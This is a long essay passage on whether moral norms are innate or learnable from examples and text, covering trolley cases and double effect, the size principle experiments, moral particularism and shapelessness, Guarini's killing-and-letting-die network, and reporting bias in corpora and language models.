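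The argument from the poverty of the moral stimulus has the same form as the argument about language. People acquire particular moral principles. The praise, scolding and examples a child meets fit those principles, but they also fit many others that people never adopt. Adults don't teach the principles explicitly, and mostly couldn't. Mikhail concludes that at least some of the principles are innate.

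The argument depends on two factual claims: that people have these principles, and that children lack the evidence to learn them. The trolley cases are the main evidence for the first.

### A pair of trolley cases

Lopez (2018) describes the standard pair of trolley cases in *Learning Moral Rules*. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. In the switch case, a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people say it is permissible to pull the switch but not to push the man, although either act would kill one person and save five.

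Mikhail's analysis starts with a plain description of what happens and adds structure to it in steps, which Demont (2013) sets out in *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions*. The mind describes the act, puts the events in order, works out which caused which, labels the effects good or bad, and assigns intentions. Finally, it checks for basic legal wrongs such as battery, which is touching someone without their actual or presumed consent.

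| Step | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Pulling the switch | Pushing the man |
| Events that follow | The trolley turns away from the five, then hits one man | The man lands on the track, and the trolley hits him and stops |
| Good effect | Five people survive | Five people survive |
| Bad effect | One man dies | One man dies |
| End | Saving the five | Saving the five |
| Means | Turning the trolley | Putting the man in its way |
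| Role of the battery | Side effect | Means |
| Verdict | Permissible | Forbidden |

Mikhail classifies the man's death in the footbridge case as a side effect, not a means. He presumes good intentions, so he treats bad effects as side effects and good effects as ends. The plan also doesn't require the man to die, since the five would still be safe if he somehow survived. But it does require putting his body on the track, which is battery. In the switch case the trolley also strikes a man without his consent, but the plan would work just as well if the side track were empty.

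The two verdicts follow from the principle of double effect, under which a harmful act may be permissible if the harm is only a side effect of achieving a greater good, but not if it is the means of achieving it. The stories in these experiments don't mention means or side effects, so readers have to work out for themselves whether the harm is a means or a side effect. In web surveys by Hauser, Mikhail and others, answers to such dilemmas fitted the principle and varied little with age, gender, education, religion or nationality, although the sample covered a limited range of people. Most respondents could not give a justification that accounted for their answers.

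These results are good evidence that people are sensitive to the difference between means and side effects, but weaker evidence that the whole analysis describes what happens in people's minds, because a simpler process might give the same two verdicts. Demont also asks where the concept of battery comes from. If it is innate, it is hard to imagine how anyone could verify that a small child has a concept involving hypothetical consent. If children learn it, they learn an essential part of the supposed grammar from experience.

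### Instruction, emotion and general learning

Critics of moral grammar argue that children get more evidence than the poverty of the stimulus argument allows. Dwyer's version of the argument is a good test because it concerns something children demonstrably do. By the age of two or three, they start treating hitting as more serious than a breach of etiquette, and as wrong regardless of what the adults in charge say. Parents punish both without explaining the difference, and parenting styles vary widely. Dwyer concludes that the capacity to draw the distinction is innate.

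Prinz replies that parents do show children the difference. Studies have found that parents of children as young as three tend to respond to moral offences with force and talk of rights, and to breaches of convention with reasoning and talk of social order. Researchers have reported such differences in Japan and India too. Other children will also laugh at a child who wears pyjamas to school but turn against one who starts fights. This seems a convincing answer to Dwyer, since a child could learn the distinction just by noticing which acts make people angry.

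Prinz's answer is less convincing about how children extend what they know to new cases. He argues that adults tell children not to harm others, and that a child can apply this to axe murder without ever having seen one. But "don't harm others" forbids both pulling the switch and pushing the man, so it doesn't distinguish the two. Adults also seem to give less instruction than Prinz supposes. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, cite research on family conversations showing that young children rarely receive explicit moral instruction, and that what they do receive is usually something like "no!" or "don't!" Prinz challenged nativists to name one generalisation that children make without enough instruction. The distinction between means and side effects seems a reasonable candidate.

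Emotion might explain this difference without a grammar. Prinz argues that moral rules depend on emotions of blame, such as anger at others and guilt about oneself, which parents attach to kinds of behaviour through punishment. He points out that psychopaths, who have little fear, sadness or guilt, tend to treat moral rules as conventions. Pushing a man to his death is also more upsetting to imagine than pulling a switch. In *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, Nichols and Mallon tested whether this upset explains the verdicts by using versions of the dilemmas with very little emotional force, in which a child had to break one teacup to save five. People's judgements showed a parallel difference in two experiments. So emotion alone probably doesn't explain the pattern, and rules seem to contribute to it.

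Other critics doubt the comparison between morality and language. Emmanuel Dupoux and Pierre Jacob argued in 2007 that grammatical concepts are of limited use for understanding moral judgement, its development or its diversity. The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued that adults organise children's surroundings so that moral learning is easy, partly by telling them stories about admirable and shameful acts. If Sterelny is right, children have plenty of evidence to learn from, and much of it is the kind of story that also appears in books.

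The theory still has defenders. Mahlmann (2023), in *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law*, uses Chomsky's distinction between competence (what someone knows) and performance (what they do with it on a given occasion). Linguists need this distinction because people who know a grammar still make mistakes when they are tired. It is riskier in ethics, because, as Demont warns, if the researchers who build the theory also decide which judgements reflect real competence, they may count only those it predicts.

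### The size principle

The critics still had to explain how a child could get from a few scoldings to a subtle distinction. In 2016, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues proposed an answer in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, based on the size principle, which psychologists had already used to explain how children learn words. May (2023) illustrates the principle with dice in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*. A friend picks one of several dice, which have between six and ten sides, and rolls it twelve times without getting more than five. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but the six-sided one is the most likely. The rolls are about 460 times as probable with six sides as with ten.

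Word learning seems to work similarly. In an experiment that Lopez describes, three- and four-year-olds who heard a new word applied to one Dalmatian took it to mean dogs in general. When they heard it applied to three Dalmatians, they took it to mean Dalmatians. If the word meant "dog", it would be a suspicious coincidence for all three examples to have spots.

Nichols and colleagues applied this reasoning to rules. Let h be a possible rule and |h| the number of kinds of violation it covers. If someone picks n examples at random from those violations, and all of them fit the rule, then

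p(examples | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

Suppose a child is learning a rule about toys on the floor. The narrow rule forbids putting them there, which a child can do in 4 ways. The broad rule also forbids letting them end up or stay there, which adds 8 ways, for 12 in all. The child sees adults object three times, each time to someone putting a toy on the floor. These examples fit both rules, but their probability is (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, under the narrow rule and (1/12)³, or 1 in 1,728, under the broad one, so they favour the narrow rule by 27 to 1. A child who had thought the two rules equally likely should now be about 96% confident in the narrow one, even though nobody has said that leaving toys on the floor is allowed.

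This is how Nichols and colleagues explain why many moral rules forbid causing something but not allowing it to happen. May reports that Nichols later gave a similar explanation of double effect. Someone who makes a classmate cry to create a diversion intends the harm, while someone who sets off a fire alarm knowing it will make a classmate cry only foresees it. A rule against intended harms is narrower than one against all foreseen harms, so a child who hears only about intended harms should prefer the narrower rule. On this account, the absence of other examples is itself evidence, so the child has more to learn from than it first appears.

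### Experiments on learning rules

*Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the original paper, describes some of its experiments. When the examples showed someone breaking an unfamiliar rule by causing an outcome, participants applied the rule to other acts that caused such outcomes, but not to failures to prevent them. They applied it to such failures only when the examples included some.

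These results fit the size principle, but it may not fully explain them. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that participants inferred that the rule covered only acts after a single example of someone intentionally causing the outcome. In the toy example, one violation favours the narrow rule by only 3 to 1, so participants probably expected a narrow rule from the start.

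Nativists could say that this expectation is innate. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn it. If someone has opened several bags of marbles and found only one colour in each, then draws a blue marble from a new bag, they will expect the rest to be blue. Similarly, someone who has learned many rules against acts will expect the next rule to be against an act. Ayars and Nichols found that the expectation weakened after participants had met rules of other kinds. This is evidence that experience can change the expectation, but it doesn't show how the expectation began, because adults bring years of experience to any experiment.

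Partington and colleagues tested the size principle more directly by varying the size of the group that a rule might cover. They told 480 adults about an island shared by two imaginary groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About a third of each group wore a ribbon. A video pointed out four ribbon-wearers from one group and said that each was breaking a rule. Participants then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking it too. If the examples come from a small minority, the principle strongly favours a rule for that group alone.

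| Share of the islanders in the group with the violations | Adults who applied the rule to the other group | Prediction for a learner with no prior preference |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 39% | 6% |
| 80% | 48% | 29% |

People's answers moved in the expected direction, but people generalised far more than the formula predicts. Among 120 children, seven- and eight-year-olds responded to group size much as adults did, while five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone regardless of group size.

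Partington and colleagues conclude that people start with a preference for rules that cover everyone. Learners need some preference of this kind, because if they gave every possible rule the same initial probability, the size principle would always favour the smallest one, which forbids only the examples already seen, and they would never generalise. Participants also preferred narrow rules in experiments on whether a rule covered omissions, but broad rules in experiments on whom a rule covered. The size principle alone cannot produce both preferences, so much of the explanation has to come from what learners assume beforehand. Nativists and their critics can still disagree about where those assumptions come from.

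Nativists also object that this account assumes the learner already has concepts such as agent, cause, intention and wrong, which it needs to compare a rule against acts with a rule against outcomes. The rules in the experiments are also much simpler than rules about self-defence, negligence or the duty to rescue, which require people to compare an act with its alternatives. May, who is more sympathetic to the account, similarly argues that people often wrong each other by omission, as with unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays, and that a theory of moral learning should explain those rules too.

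Learners can also infer a broad rule from narrow examples if they ask what the rule is for. *Learning social rules* suggests that people do this when they reflect on the rules they have been taught. For example, a child might be scolded for opening a gate because the dog could escape. If the child understands the reason, that one scolding is enough to work out that walking past an open gate is also bad. The size principle instead favours the narrower conclusion that only opening the gate is wrong.

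### Where the examples come from

The figure of 27 to 1 depends on the examples being a random sample of the violations of the true rule. Lopez acknowledges in a reply to a reader that the inference relies on the learner expecting random, representative examples. For example, three Dalmatians are a suspicious coincidence if the speaker chose three dogs at random, but not if the speaker breeds Dalmatians.

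Much of what happens at home doesn't fit the assumption. Parents scold children for what they actually do, and toddlers often throw toys. Suppose a child throws toys three times for reasons unrelated to any rule, and a parent says "no" each time. The parent would object to every throw under either the narrow or the broad rule, so the three scoldings favour neither, and the odds are 1 to 1 instead of 27 to 1. The child could still learn from other occasions, for example if a parent saw a toy left on the floor and didn't mind.

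Text partly fits the assumption, because writers often set out to describe violations but don't choose them at random. Suppose the broad rule about toys is true, and people write about each way of putting a toy on the floor ten times as often as each way of leaving one there. Then 40 of every 48 reports, or five in six, will be about putting toys on the floor. Three such reports favour the narrow rule by only (6/5)³, or about 1.7 to 1. A learner that treated them as a random sample would still calculate 27 to 1 and be far too confident in the narrow rule.

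The amount of text makes up for some of this. If the broad rule were true, about 17 of every 100 reports would still concern toys left on the floor, and one clear report of that kind would rule out the narrow rule. So if thousands of people condemn breaking promises and nobody condemns failing to stop a stranger from breaking one, the narrow rule is probably right. The exception would be a violation that people condemn but rarely write about.

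Writers also often state directly what a rule does not cover, as when a judge rules that a bystander had no duty to intervene. Partington and colleagues want to explain how children manage without such evidence, but advice columns and court reports contain plenty of it. Still, a learner from text should be cautious about treating silence as permission. In *Rational rules*, Nichols tries to explain how people come to believe that whatever is not forbidden is allowed. As May describes it, the explanation relies on teaching. If a helpful teacher lists what a child must not do, the child can infer that everything else is fine. Text corpora are not compiled as lists of prohibitions, so the same inference is much less safe there.

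Pretraining has an effect similar to the size principle. If a model divides its probability equally among 12 kinds of complaint when only 4 ever appear, it gives each of those 4 a third of the probability it could have, so training pushes it towards the narrower pattern. But this teaches the model which violations people complain about in writing. It needs other evidence to learn whether the norm itself is equally narrow.

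### What a model's success could show about innateness

Suppose a model trained only on text judged thousands of new cases correctly, including pairs that differed only in whether a harm was a means or a side effect. That would show that text contains enough evidence for a learner without a built-in moral grammar, and so refute the strong claim that no general learning procedure could acquire these distinctions from any amount of evidence. It would also partly answer the objection that Nichols takes concepts such as intention and cause for granted, because the model would have had to learn what it needed of those concepts from text too.

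If a model learned moral rules from text, that would not show that children learn morality in the same way. The poverty argument is about the evidence a child has, and a large model is trained on far more, including discussions of trolley cases. Philosophers have published explanations of the principle of double effect for decades, so a model could learn it from a textbook even though most people cannot put it into words.

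If a model learned norms well from text, that would not show that people lack an innate moral grammar. Writers would use such a grammar whenever they praised or blamed someone, so their verdicts would follow a pattern. A model could learn that pattern from millions of verdicts, even if no child could learn it from a few hundred.

A fairer test of the poverty argument would copy the experiments on syntax. Researchers could take about as many words of text as a child hears, remove every passage that discusses intended and unintended harm, train a small model on the rest, and test it on new pairs of cases. May suggests that if AI systems failed to learn moral rules under the conditions children face, this might count against Nichols. But the result would be hard to interpret, since a child also sees faces, gets hurt and gets into trouble. Small models trained on that much text could not work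 out from "let alone" which of two things costs more. They would probably fail the moral test too, because they couldn't follow what happens in the cases.

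## The view that no finite set of examples fixes the pattern

Most nativists and their critics agree that people have moral rules, though they disagree about how people acquire them. Moral particularists doubt that people have such rules. They argue that moral verdicts do not follow from general principles, because a feature's moral weight changes with context. If they are right, nobody can write down what a learner of norms has to learn, and it is less obvious how a finite number of examples could teach it.

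Particularists reject only certain kinds of rule. *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* points out that they can accept "murder is always wrong" if "murder" just means wrongful killing. They object to informative rules, especially those that go from a non-moral description, such as "he told her something false", to a moral verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes a more cautious version of the view, which allows that there may be some moral principles but treats them as at best crutches that a morally sensitive person would not need.

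### Vehicles in the park

Written rules raise a milder form of the problem. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart later called this feature of rules "open texture". It arises partly because general words have unclear boundaries and partly because lawmakers cannot foresee every case. A council that banned vehicles to keep the park quiet may never have thought about a child in an electric toy car, and so may not have decided whether quiet matters more than the child's fun.

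Hart thought that the rule at least had a clear core. Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied with the case of local patriots who want to put a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is not obvious that the rule keeps it out. Fuller argued that people use a rule's purpose to decide even the cases that look clear.

Open texture is a fairly modest problem for learning. Most cases are clear, and examples can teach those. An unclear case may have no answer until somebody decides it, so a learner that cannot say whether toy cars are allowed has not missed anything, as long as it recognizes that the question is open.

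### McDowell on knowing what to do

The philosopher John McDowell argues for a stronger claim, called uncodifiability, that no set of rules captures what a virtuous person knows. Someone who mechanically applied a written rule for kindness would eventually meet a case where they could see that the rule gave the wrong answer. McDowell wrote in 1979 that "occasion by occasion, one knows what to do" by being a person who sees situations in a certain way. A kind person, for example, notices that a friend wants to be left alone without deducing it from a principle about friends.

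The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports a good reply. Native speakers also just "see" that a sentence is ungrammatical, yet grammar may still follow rules. So if people judge without consulting a rule, that is weak evidence that there isn't one.

McDowell has a further argument, which he takes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose a teacher writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and asks a pupil to continue. Almost everyone writes 10, but the examples also fit

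a(n) = 2n + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)

for any value of c. If c is 0 the next number is 10, and if c is 1 it is 34. Longer lists don't help, because one can write a similar formula for any finite list. McDowell concludes that even in arithmetic, people cannot grasp the rule independently of the inclinations they acquired when somebody taught it to them. They agree on 10 because they share those inclinations.

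The argument is right that no finite set of examples fixes a pattern, but this is true of every subject, so it cannot show that norms are harder to learn than arithmetic or syntax. It does show that a learner needs some tendency to continue a pattern in one way rather than another. Researchers have to test whether a language model's tendencies match people's closely enough.

### Reasons that change direction

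Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, bases his case on the claim that a fact can be a reason in one situation and not in another. In one of his examples, someone borrows a book from a friend and then discovers that the friend stole it from a library. Borrowing a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them. Dancy thinks that here it is no reason at all, rather than a reason outweighed by the library's claim.

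Particularists call this holism about reasons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, the funniness of a remark is usually a reason to make it, but this reason may disappear if the remark is also offensive, and may become stronger if everyone is too gloomy. Some reasons reverse. If someone would enjoy an act, that normally counts in its favour, but it counts against the act if what they would enjoy is the cruelty.

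Holism does not show that there are no rules. Let e be 1 if a person enjoys an act and 0 if not, and let c be 1 if what they enjoy is its cruelty and 0 otherwise. Then a rule could be

contribution of enjoyment = e × (1 − 2c)

Harmless enjoyment contributes +1 and cruel enjoyment −1, so a one-line rule can describe a reason that changes direction. Generalists, who defend moral principles, likewise argue that the ways context changes reasons may themselves follow rules. Holism does mean that a learner needs more varied examples, since someone who had seen only harmless enjoyment could not know about the exception for cruelty. But holism does not imply that every combination of features could have its own unpredictable verdict, in which case a learner would need over a million examples to cover just 20 yes-or-no features.

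In Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), Garrett Cullity shows that the two claims are independent, because some philosophers reject both exceptionless finite principles and the idea that reasons change direction, while others accept both. He also describes the difficulty of stating the rule about enjoyment properly. Excluding sadism is not enough, because people can enjoy watching harm without malice, or enjoy destruction that harms nobody. The only brief rule that covers the exceptions seems to be that "innocuous" or "morally permissible" enjoyment counts in favour of an act, but a learner would already need moral knowledge to apply it.

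### Shapelessness

Particularists think this difficulty is general. Shapelessness is the claim that right actions share no pattern that can be described without moral terms, and philosophers say the same of cruel, kind or brave acts. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* collects the usual examples. Margaret Little points out that someone can be cruel by kicking a dog, making fun of a person who is easily hurt, or leaving somebody off a guest list, while a doctor who causes pain with a spinal tap is not cruel. She sees no way to say what cruel acts have in common without using the idea of cruelty.

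Simon Kirchin gives the example of refusing chocolate to a small child who badly wants it. This might be cruel, but it might be kind if the refusal is meant to protect her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings, it might be kinder to share the chocolate anyway. Kirchin thinks that such details could be added indefinitely. Debbie Roberts adds that if a matching non-moral pattern existed, an outsider could learn to apply a community's moral words correctly without engaging with its values at all, which she finds implausible.

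Väyrynen distinguishes two versions of the thesis. On the weaker version, the meaning of "cruel" does not include a non-moral description of cruel acts. This is plausible but doesn't prevent learning, because a pattern can exist without being part of a word's meaning. People used "water" correctly for centuries before anyone knew that water contains hydrogen. On the stronger version, even someone who knew exactly which acts are cruel would find no non-moral pattern in them. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for this version in the literature. The strongest conclusion he has seen anyone explicitly defend is that this version may be true for all we know.

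He also argues that the examples show nothing special about moral words. It is hard to say what all painful things have in common without using the idea of pain, and philosophers have famously struggled to define even "horse" and "red" in other terms. His argument is about what follows from shapelessness in moral philosophy, but it also matters for learnability. Small children learn "horse" from a handful of examples, so if "cruel" is shapeless only in the way "horse" is, its shapelessness is no reason to expect it to be hard to learn.

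### The argument from patterns

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith used the fact that people learn moral words as an argument against particularism. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, first published in 2000, they accept that new information can reverse a verdict. Someone breaks a promise, which seems wrong. It turns out that this was necessary to save a life, which makes it seem right, and then that many more people died as a result, which makes it seem wrong again. But they think that there must be a pattern behind these changes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* and Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, both set out their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

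1. Two situations that are exactly alike in every non-moral respect are also alike morally.
2. There is therefore a list, perhaps an endless one, of all the non-moral ways an act could be that would make it right.
3. People learn the word "right" from a finite number of cases and then apply it correctly to new ones.
4. They could not do this unless the cases on the list had something non-moral in common, which they have picked up.
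5. Right acts therefore share a pattern, and the statement that acts with this pattern are right is a moral principle.

Wittgenstein observed that no single feature seems to unite all games, which only resemble one another in overlapping ways. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that games might still fit a looser pattern, in which each has at least one of several features, so that "F₁ or F₂ or F₃" describes them all. They also allow that the pattern may be enormously complex. This makes their conclusion weaker than it sounds, because a principle describing such a pattern might be too long for anyone to state or follow.

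Particularists generally accept the first two steps, and most accept the third. However, Tsu mentions experimental work suggesting that people's moral concepts may be rather muddled, and some philosophers think that even a wise person's judgement can fail in completely new circumstances. The two sides disagree about step 4.

### Three answers to step 4

One answer is that cruel acts share a pattern, their cruelty, which only someone with evaluative concepts can see. Jackson, Pettit and Smith would find this unsatisfying. If moral differences always depend on non-moral ones, people must be responding to something non-moral when they call a new act cruel, and it would be incredible for them to agree so consistently if cruel acts had no non-moral pattern. A learner could recognize cruelty partly through other evaluative ideas, such as contempt or humiliation, but it would eventually have to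 connect some of these to non-evaluative facts.

McDowell's work suggests that shared human responses connect the examples of a pattern. The things people find funny may have little in common except that people laugh at them, and cruel acts may be linked only by how people react to them. Tsu gives the example of an elderly man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer would see filial piety, but a foreigner could watch several such dances and notice everything they had in common without knowing why they counted as piety.

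Tsu admits that this does not prove there is no pattern. McDowell says only that there need not be one, whereas Jackson, Pettit and Smith say there must be. It seems there must be a pattern in some sense, because a human brain is finite and whatever makes it react must have some finite description, even if that description is as complicated as the brain. But nobody could use such a description to decide a new case, and McDowell could fairly say that people don't need it.

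The remaining answer is that learners do not need a common pattern. Tsu draws on Eleanor Rosch's research on prototypes, the typical examples of a category. People recognize robins as birds faster than they recognize penguins as birds, which suggests that they have learned what typical birds are like rather than a feature that all birds share. He also cites work on default reasoning. People who are told that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety flies, then withdraw the conclusion when they hear that Tweety is a penguin. People also apply the word "jade" consistently to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemistry.

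These examples do refute the idea that a learner needs one feature common to every case. They are less convincing against the idea that a learner needs a pattern. If an animal counts as a bird because it has enough of the typical features, then the rule is

Σ wᵢfᵢ > t

where fᵢ is 1 if the animal has feature i and 0 if not, wᵢ is how much that feature matters, and t is a threshold. That is a pattern, and a learner can estimate the weights from examples. Jade is also easy to learn because there are only two kinds. Tsu regards "jadeite or nephrite" as too trivial to count as a shared pattern, which may be fair if the question is whether morality has principles. To learn the word, though, it is enough to see examples of both.

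Tsu also objects, following Jay Garfield, that people could only learn a short, clear pattern, and that nobody has managed to state one even for "game". But a pattern can evidently be learnable without being short. Speakers learn a grammar that linguists have spent decades trying to write down, and the models that predicted 555 average ratings of everyday behaviour learned something that nobody can put into a short rule.

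Much of the disagreement about step 4 therefore seems to come from different meanings of "pattern". If a pattern is any regularity that a finite learner could use, step 4 is hard to deny. If it is a principle that a person could state, step 4 looks false, and the particularists win the argument without showing that norms are hard to learn.

### Rules, examples and text

People in this debate often conflate three claims: that people can write norms as rules, that a learner can acquire norms from examples, and that a learner without human responses can acquire them from text.

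Norms could be learnable from examples even if nobody could write them as rules. Most people can recognize a friend's face, a game or a sarcastic remark, but few could give a rule for doing so. A trained language model is, in a sense, a finite description of whatever it has learned, but it consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read as a principle. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* uses the term "surveyable standard" for a standard of limited length and complexity. Particularists may well be right that no surveyable standard captures kindness. *Rules*, a paper on the basis of morality, explores the possibility that people's own moral knowledge resembles a trained neural network more than a set of statements.

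Some rules are easy to write but impossible to learn from the examples available. Philosophers use the invented word "grue" for things that look green if examined up to today and blue if examined later. Every grue thing that anyone has seen so far is also an example of "green", so a learner can't tell from those examples which of the two words is meant.

McDowell's view raises more doubt about learning from text. If cruel acts belong together because of how humans react to them, a language model seems to be in the position of Roberts's outsider. But her outsider looks for a pattern in non-moral descriptions, while a model's corpus also contains the words "cruel", "petty" and "uncalled for", along with reports of people who flinched, apologized or stopped speaking to each other. Shapelessness implies that nobody could learn to apply "cruel" from non-moral descriptions alone, but it leaves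 open whether someone who also had millions of examples of the word in use could learn to apply it.

A model still has only a record of people's reactions, which could matter when a situation is so new that nobody has written about anything like it. The model would have to extrapolate from reactions to other things, whereas a person can imagine being affected and notice how it feels. McDowell's argument gives a reason to expect mistakes in such cases, but it does not show how common they would be.

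### A network trained on killing and letting die

Dancy suggested, in response to Jackson, Pettit and Smith, that neural networks might show how a learner could tell right from wrong without moral rules. In 2006 the philosopher Marcello Guarini tested the idea by training a small network on cases of killing and letting die, each labelled with a verdict. The network then produced plausible verdicts on many new cases.

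Guarini has described a later version in more detail. In each case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die, with one of six motives and one of eight consequences. The network receives the case one phrase at a time and keeps a memory of what came before. Its output should be 1 if the act is permissible and −1 if it is not. The network has 24 internal units and roughly 800 adjustable connections. Guarini trained it on 59 cases and tested it on another 267.

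Training worked much better when he also gave the network verdicts on incomplete cases. It might learn that "Jill kills Jack" is impermissible, and then that the same act is permissible if she was defending herself. Some networks that could not learn from complete cases alone succeeded with this method.

Guarini then examined the network's internal representations of the cases. Permissible and impermissible cases separated neatly along the direction in which the representations varied most. Guarini had not told the network which cases were alike, so it had learned a measure of similarity along with the verdicts. It classed killing someone to escape a burden imposed by others as impermissible, but by one measure its representation of that case was closer to those of the permissible cases.

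This is evidence that a learner can pick up moral verdicts from examples without anyone giving it a rule, but Guarini does not think it vindicates Dancy. He argues that modest principles describe the network's behaviour well. One is that killing always counts against an act, although how much depends on the rest of the case. He also thinks that people need principles to revise their judgements. Someone who gives different verdicts on two similar cases can ask what the relevant difference is, and may change their mind if they can't find one. The network had no way to revise the verdicts in its training data.

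The test was also too simple to settle whether a learner can acquire norms that nobody can codify. Guarini had chosen the acts, motives and consequences in advance, so the network never had to work out which features of a situation were relevant. Particularists think no list can capture those features. There were so few phrases that someone could have written out the correct verdict for every possible case. Large language models are a better test because they have to find the relevant features in ordinary prose.

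## The view that text is a sparse and distorted record

Some researchers accept that norms have a pattern but think that text contains too few examples of it, and unrepresentative ones. Guarini picked the cases his network learned from and gave each one a verdict. Nobody does this for ordinary writing. People write about what interests, annoys or worries them, and a model has to learn from whatever they wrote. Similarly, a survey can mislead because it is too small or because it reached the wrong people, and surveying more people of the same kind fixes only the first problem.

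### How often people talk about right and wrong

Americans seem to talk about morality less than they think. When a team of psychologists asked 581 Americans, they estimated on average that 21.5% of their conversations touched on it. The team also had 542 Americans carry phones with an app that recorded a short snippet of the sound around them several times an hour. At least three trained assistants read each of the 50,961 transcripts and marked any talk of care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity, along with general moral words such as "right" and "wrong". Only 4.7% of the snippets had any moral content. A trained classifier found moral content in 2.2% of 111,886 Facebook posts.

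The people with the app were not typical Americans. They included breast cancer patients and their partners, people who had just separated from a spouse, and volunteers in a meditation study. But the gap between 21.5% and 4.7% is probably too wide for that to explain. A bigger problem is that the count leaves out many everyday norms. A complaint about someone humming in a lift would probably not have counted as moral, though it is good evidence of a norm.

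Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much of a large pretraining corpus is moral content, and any estimate would depend heavily on how "moral" is defined. In the dataset behind *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026), about 51% of sentences express at least one of 19 human values, a much broader category than morality. The paper's best classifiers reached an F1 score of about 0.73, where 1 means no missed sentences and no false alarms, so an automatic count of a whole corpus would be rough.

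Counting moral words is easier but less informative. *Adaptable Moral Stances of Large Language Models on Sexist Content* (2024) reports that "care" and "caring" were the most common moral terms in the two datasets used to fine-tune the Zephyr model. But "care" also appears in "health care" and "take care", which have little to do with moral views.

### Why the obvious goes unwritten

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, questioned the assumption that people write about things roughly as often as they happen. They called the mismatch reporting bias, and showed it with counts from about a trillion words of web text:

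| Word or phrase | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 |
| breathed | 725,034 |
| hugged | 610,040 |
| was late | 368,922 |
| was on time | 23,997 |

They explain the bias partly by the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People rarely mention that a man has two legs, because everyone assumes it. People also write about what they find interesting or valuable, so a report on a forest fire will count the houses destroyed but probably not the chipmunks killed. The bias also varies by genre, since sports pages and celebrity magazines exaggerate different parts of life.

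The figures for lateness show how strong the bias could be. If b is the share of occasions on which people break a norm, then

reports of breaches ÷ reports of compliance = b/(1 − b) × (how readily people report a breach ÷ how readily they report compliance)

In the table, "was late" is about 15 times as common as "was on time". If people were late one time in twenty, b/(1 − b) would be 1/19, so writers would have to be nearly 300 times as likely to mention a late arrival as a punctual one. The true figure is surely lower, because many uses of "was late" refer to the time of day, as in "It was late and we were tired", but the direction of the bias is still clear.

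Despite these counts, a learner can tell from the words around "murdered" that people consider murder less acceptable than hugging. Norms that people hardly ever break are harder to learn. For example, the norm against sitting on a stranger's lap on a bus is too obvious to state, and people break it too rarely to produce many complaints. Gordon and Van Durme similarly argue that some basic knowledge, which people are born with or pick up before they can talk, hardly ever appears in text. They suggest that, at worst, reporting bias may limit how much human knowledge anyone can learn from text.

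Models are better at telling societies apart on norms about vulgar conduct, and writers' interests may also help explain why. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may discuss these norms more explicitly.

### Bananas, captions and bystanders

Researchers have tested whether language models inherit reporting bias, most simply with colour. In Google Books, "green banana" is much more common than "yellow banana", because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that the language models of the time exaggerated this bias. For objects with one typical colour, their answers were on average about 5% further from people's judgements than the text was.

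Larger models mostly overcame the problem. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested language models on the typical colours of 521 objects. For the 198 objects with a single typical colour, picking the colour that most often precedes the object's name in Google Books gave the right answer 44% of the time. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 82% after seeing five examples. As Google's PaLM models grew, their answers matched human judgements better and the word counts slightly less well. This may be because larger models can use more of the context. For example, writers may often mention green bananas, but they probably don't write that most bananas are green.

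Models that learn from pictures and captions have had more trouble. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) looked for four things that captions tend to leave out: where objects are in relation to each other, how many there are, what is absent, and what happened before or after. They estimated that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a collection of two billion images from the web, described where objects were. Larger versions of a model trained on this collection stayed near chance on questions about position, and more data didn't help. Translating captions from other languages into English didn't help either, so speakers of other languages apparently leave out the same things.

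Kamath and colleagues also asked people to write captions for 100 photographs, and varied the instructions:

| What the caption included | Ordinary instructions | Instructions asking for all four |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 8% | 14% |
| Number | 23% | 39% |
| Something absent | 2% | 52% |
| Before or after | 2% | 44% |

This is good evidence that people could have described these things but saw no reason to. The evidence that scale cannot help is weaker. The best commercial models in the study, all from 2024 or earlier, scored above 90% on position but at most 65% on absence. Their developers have not published their training data, so they may have collected the missing descriptions on purpose.

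Kamath and colleagues suggest that colours are easier to learn because a black shoe and a black horse look alike in the relevant way, while "before a game" and "before an exam" look quite different. Norms seem closer to "before" than to "black", since rudeness at a funeral and rudeness in a queue may have little in common on the surface.

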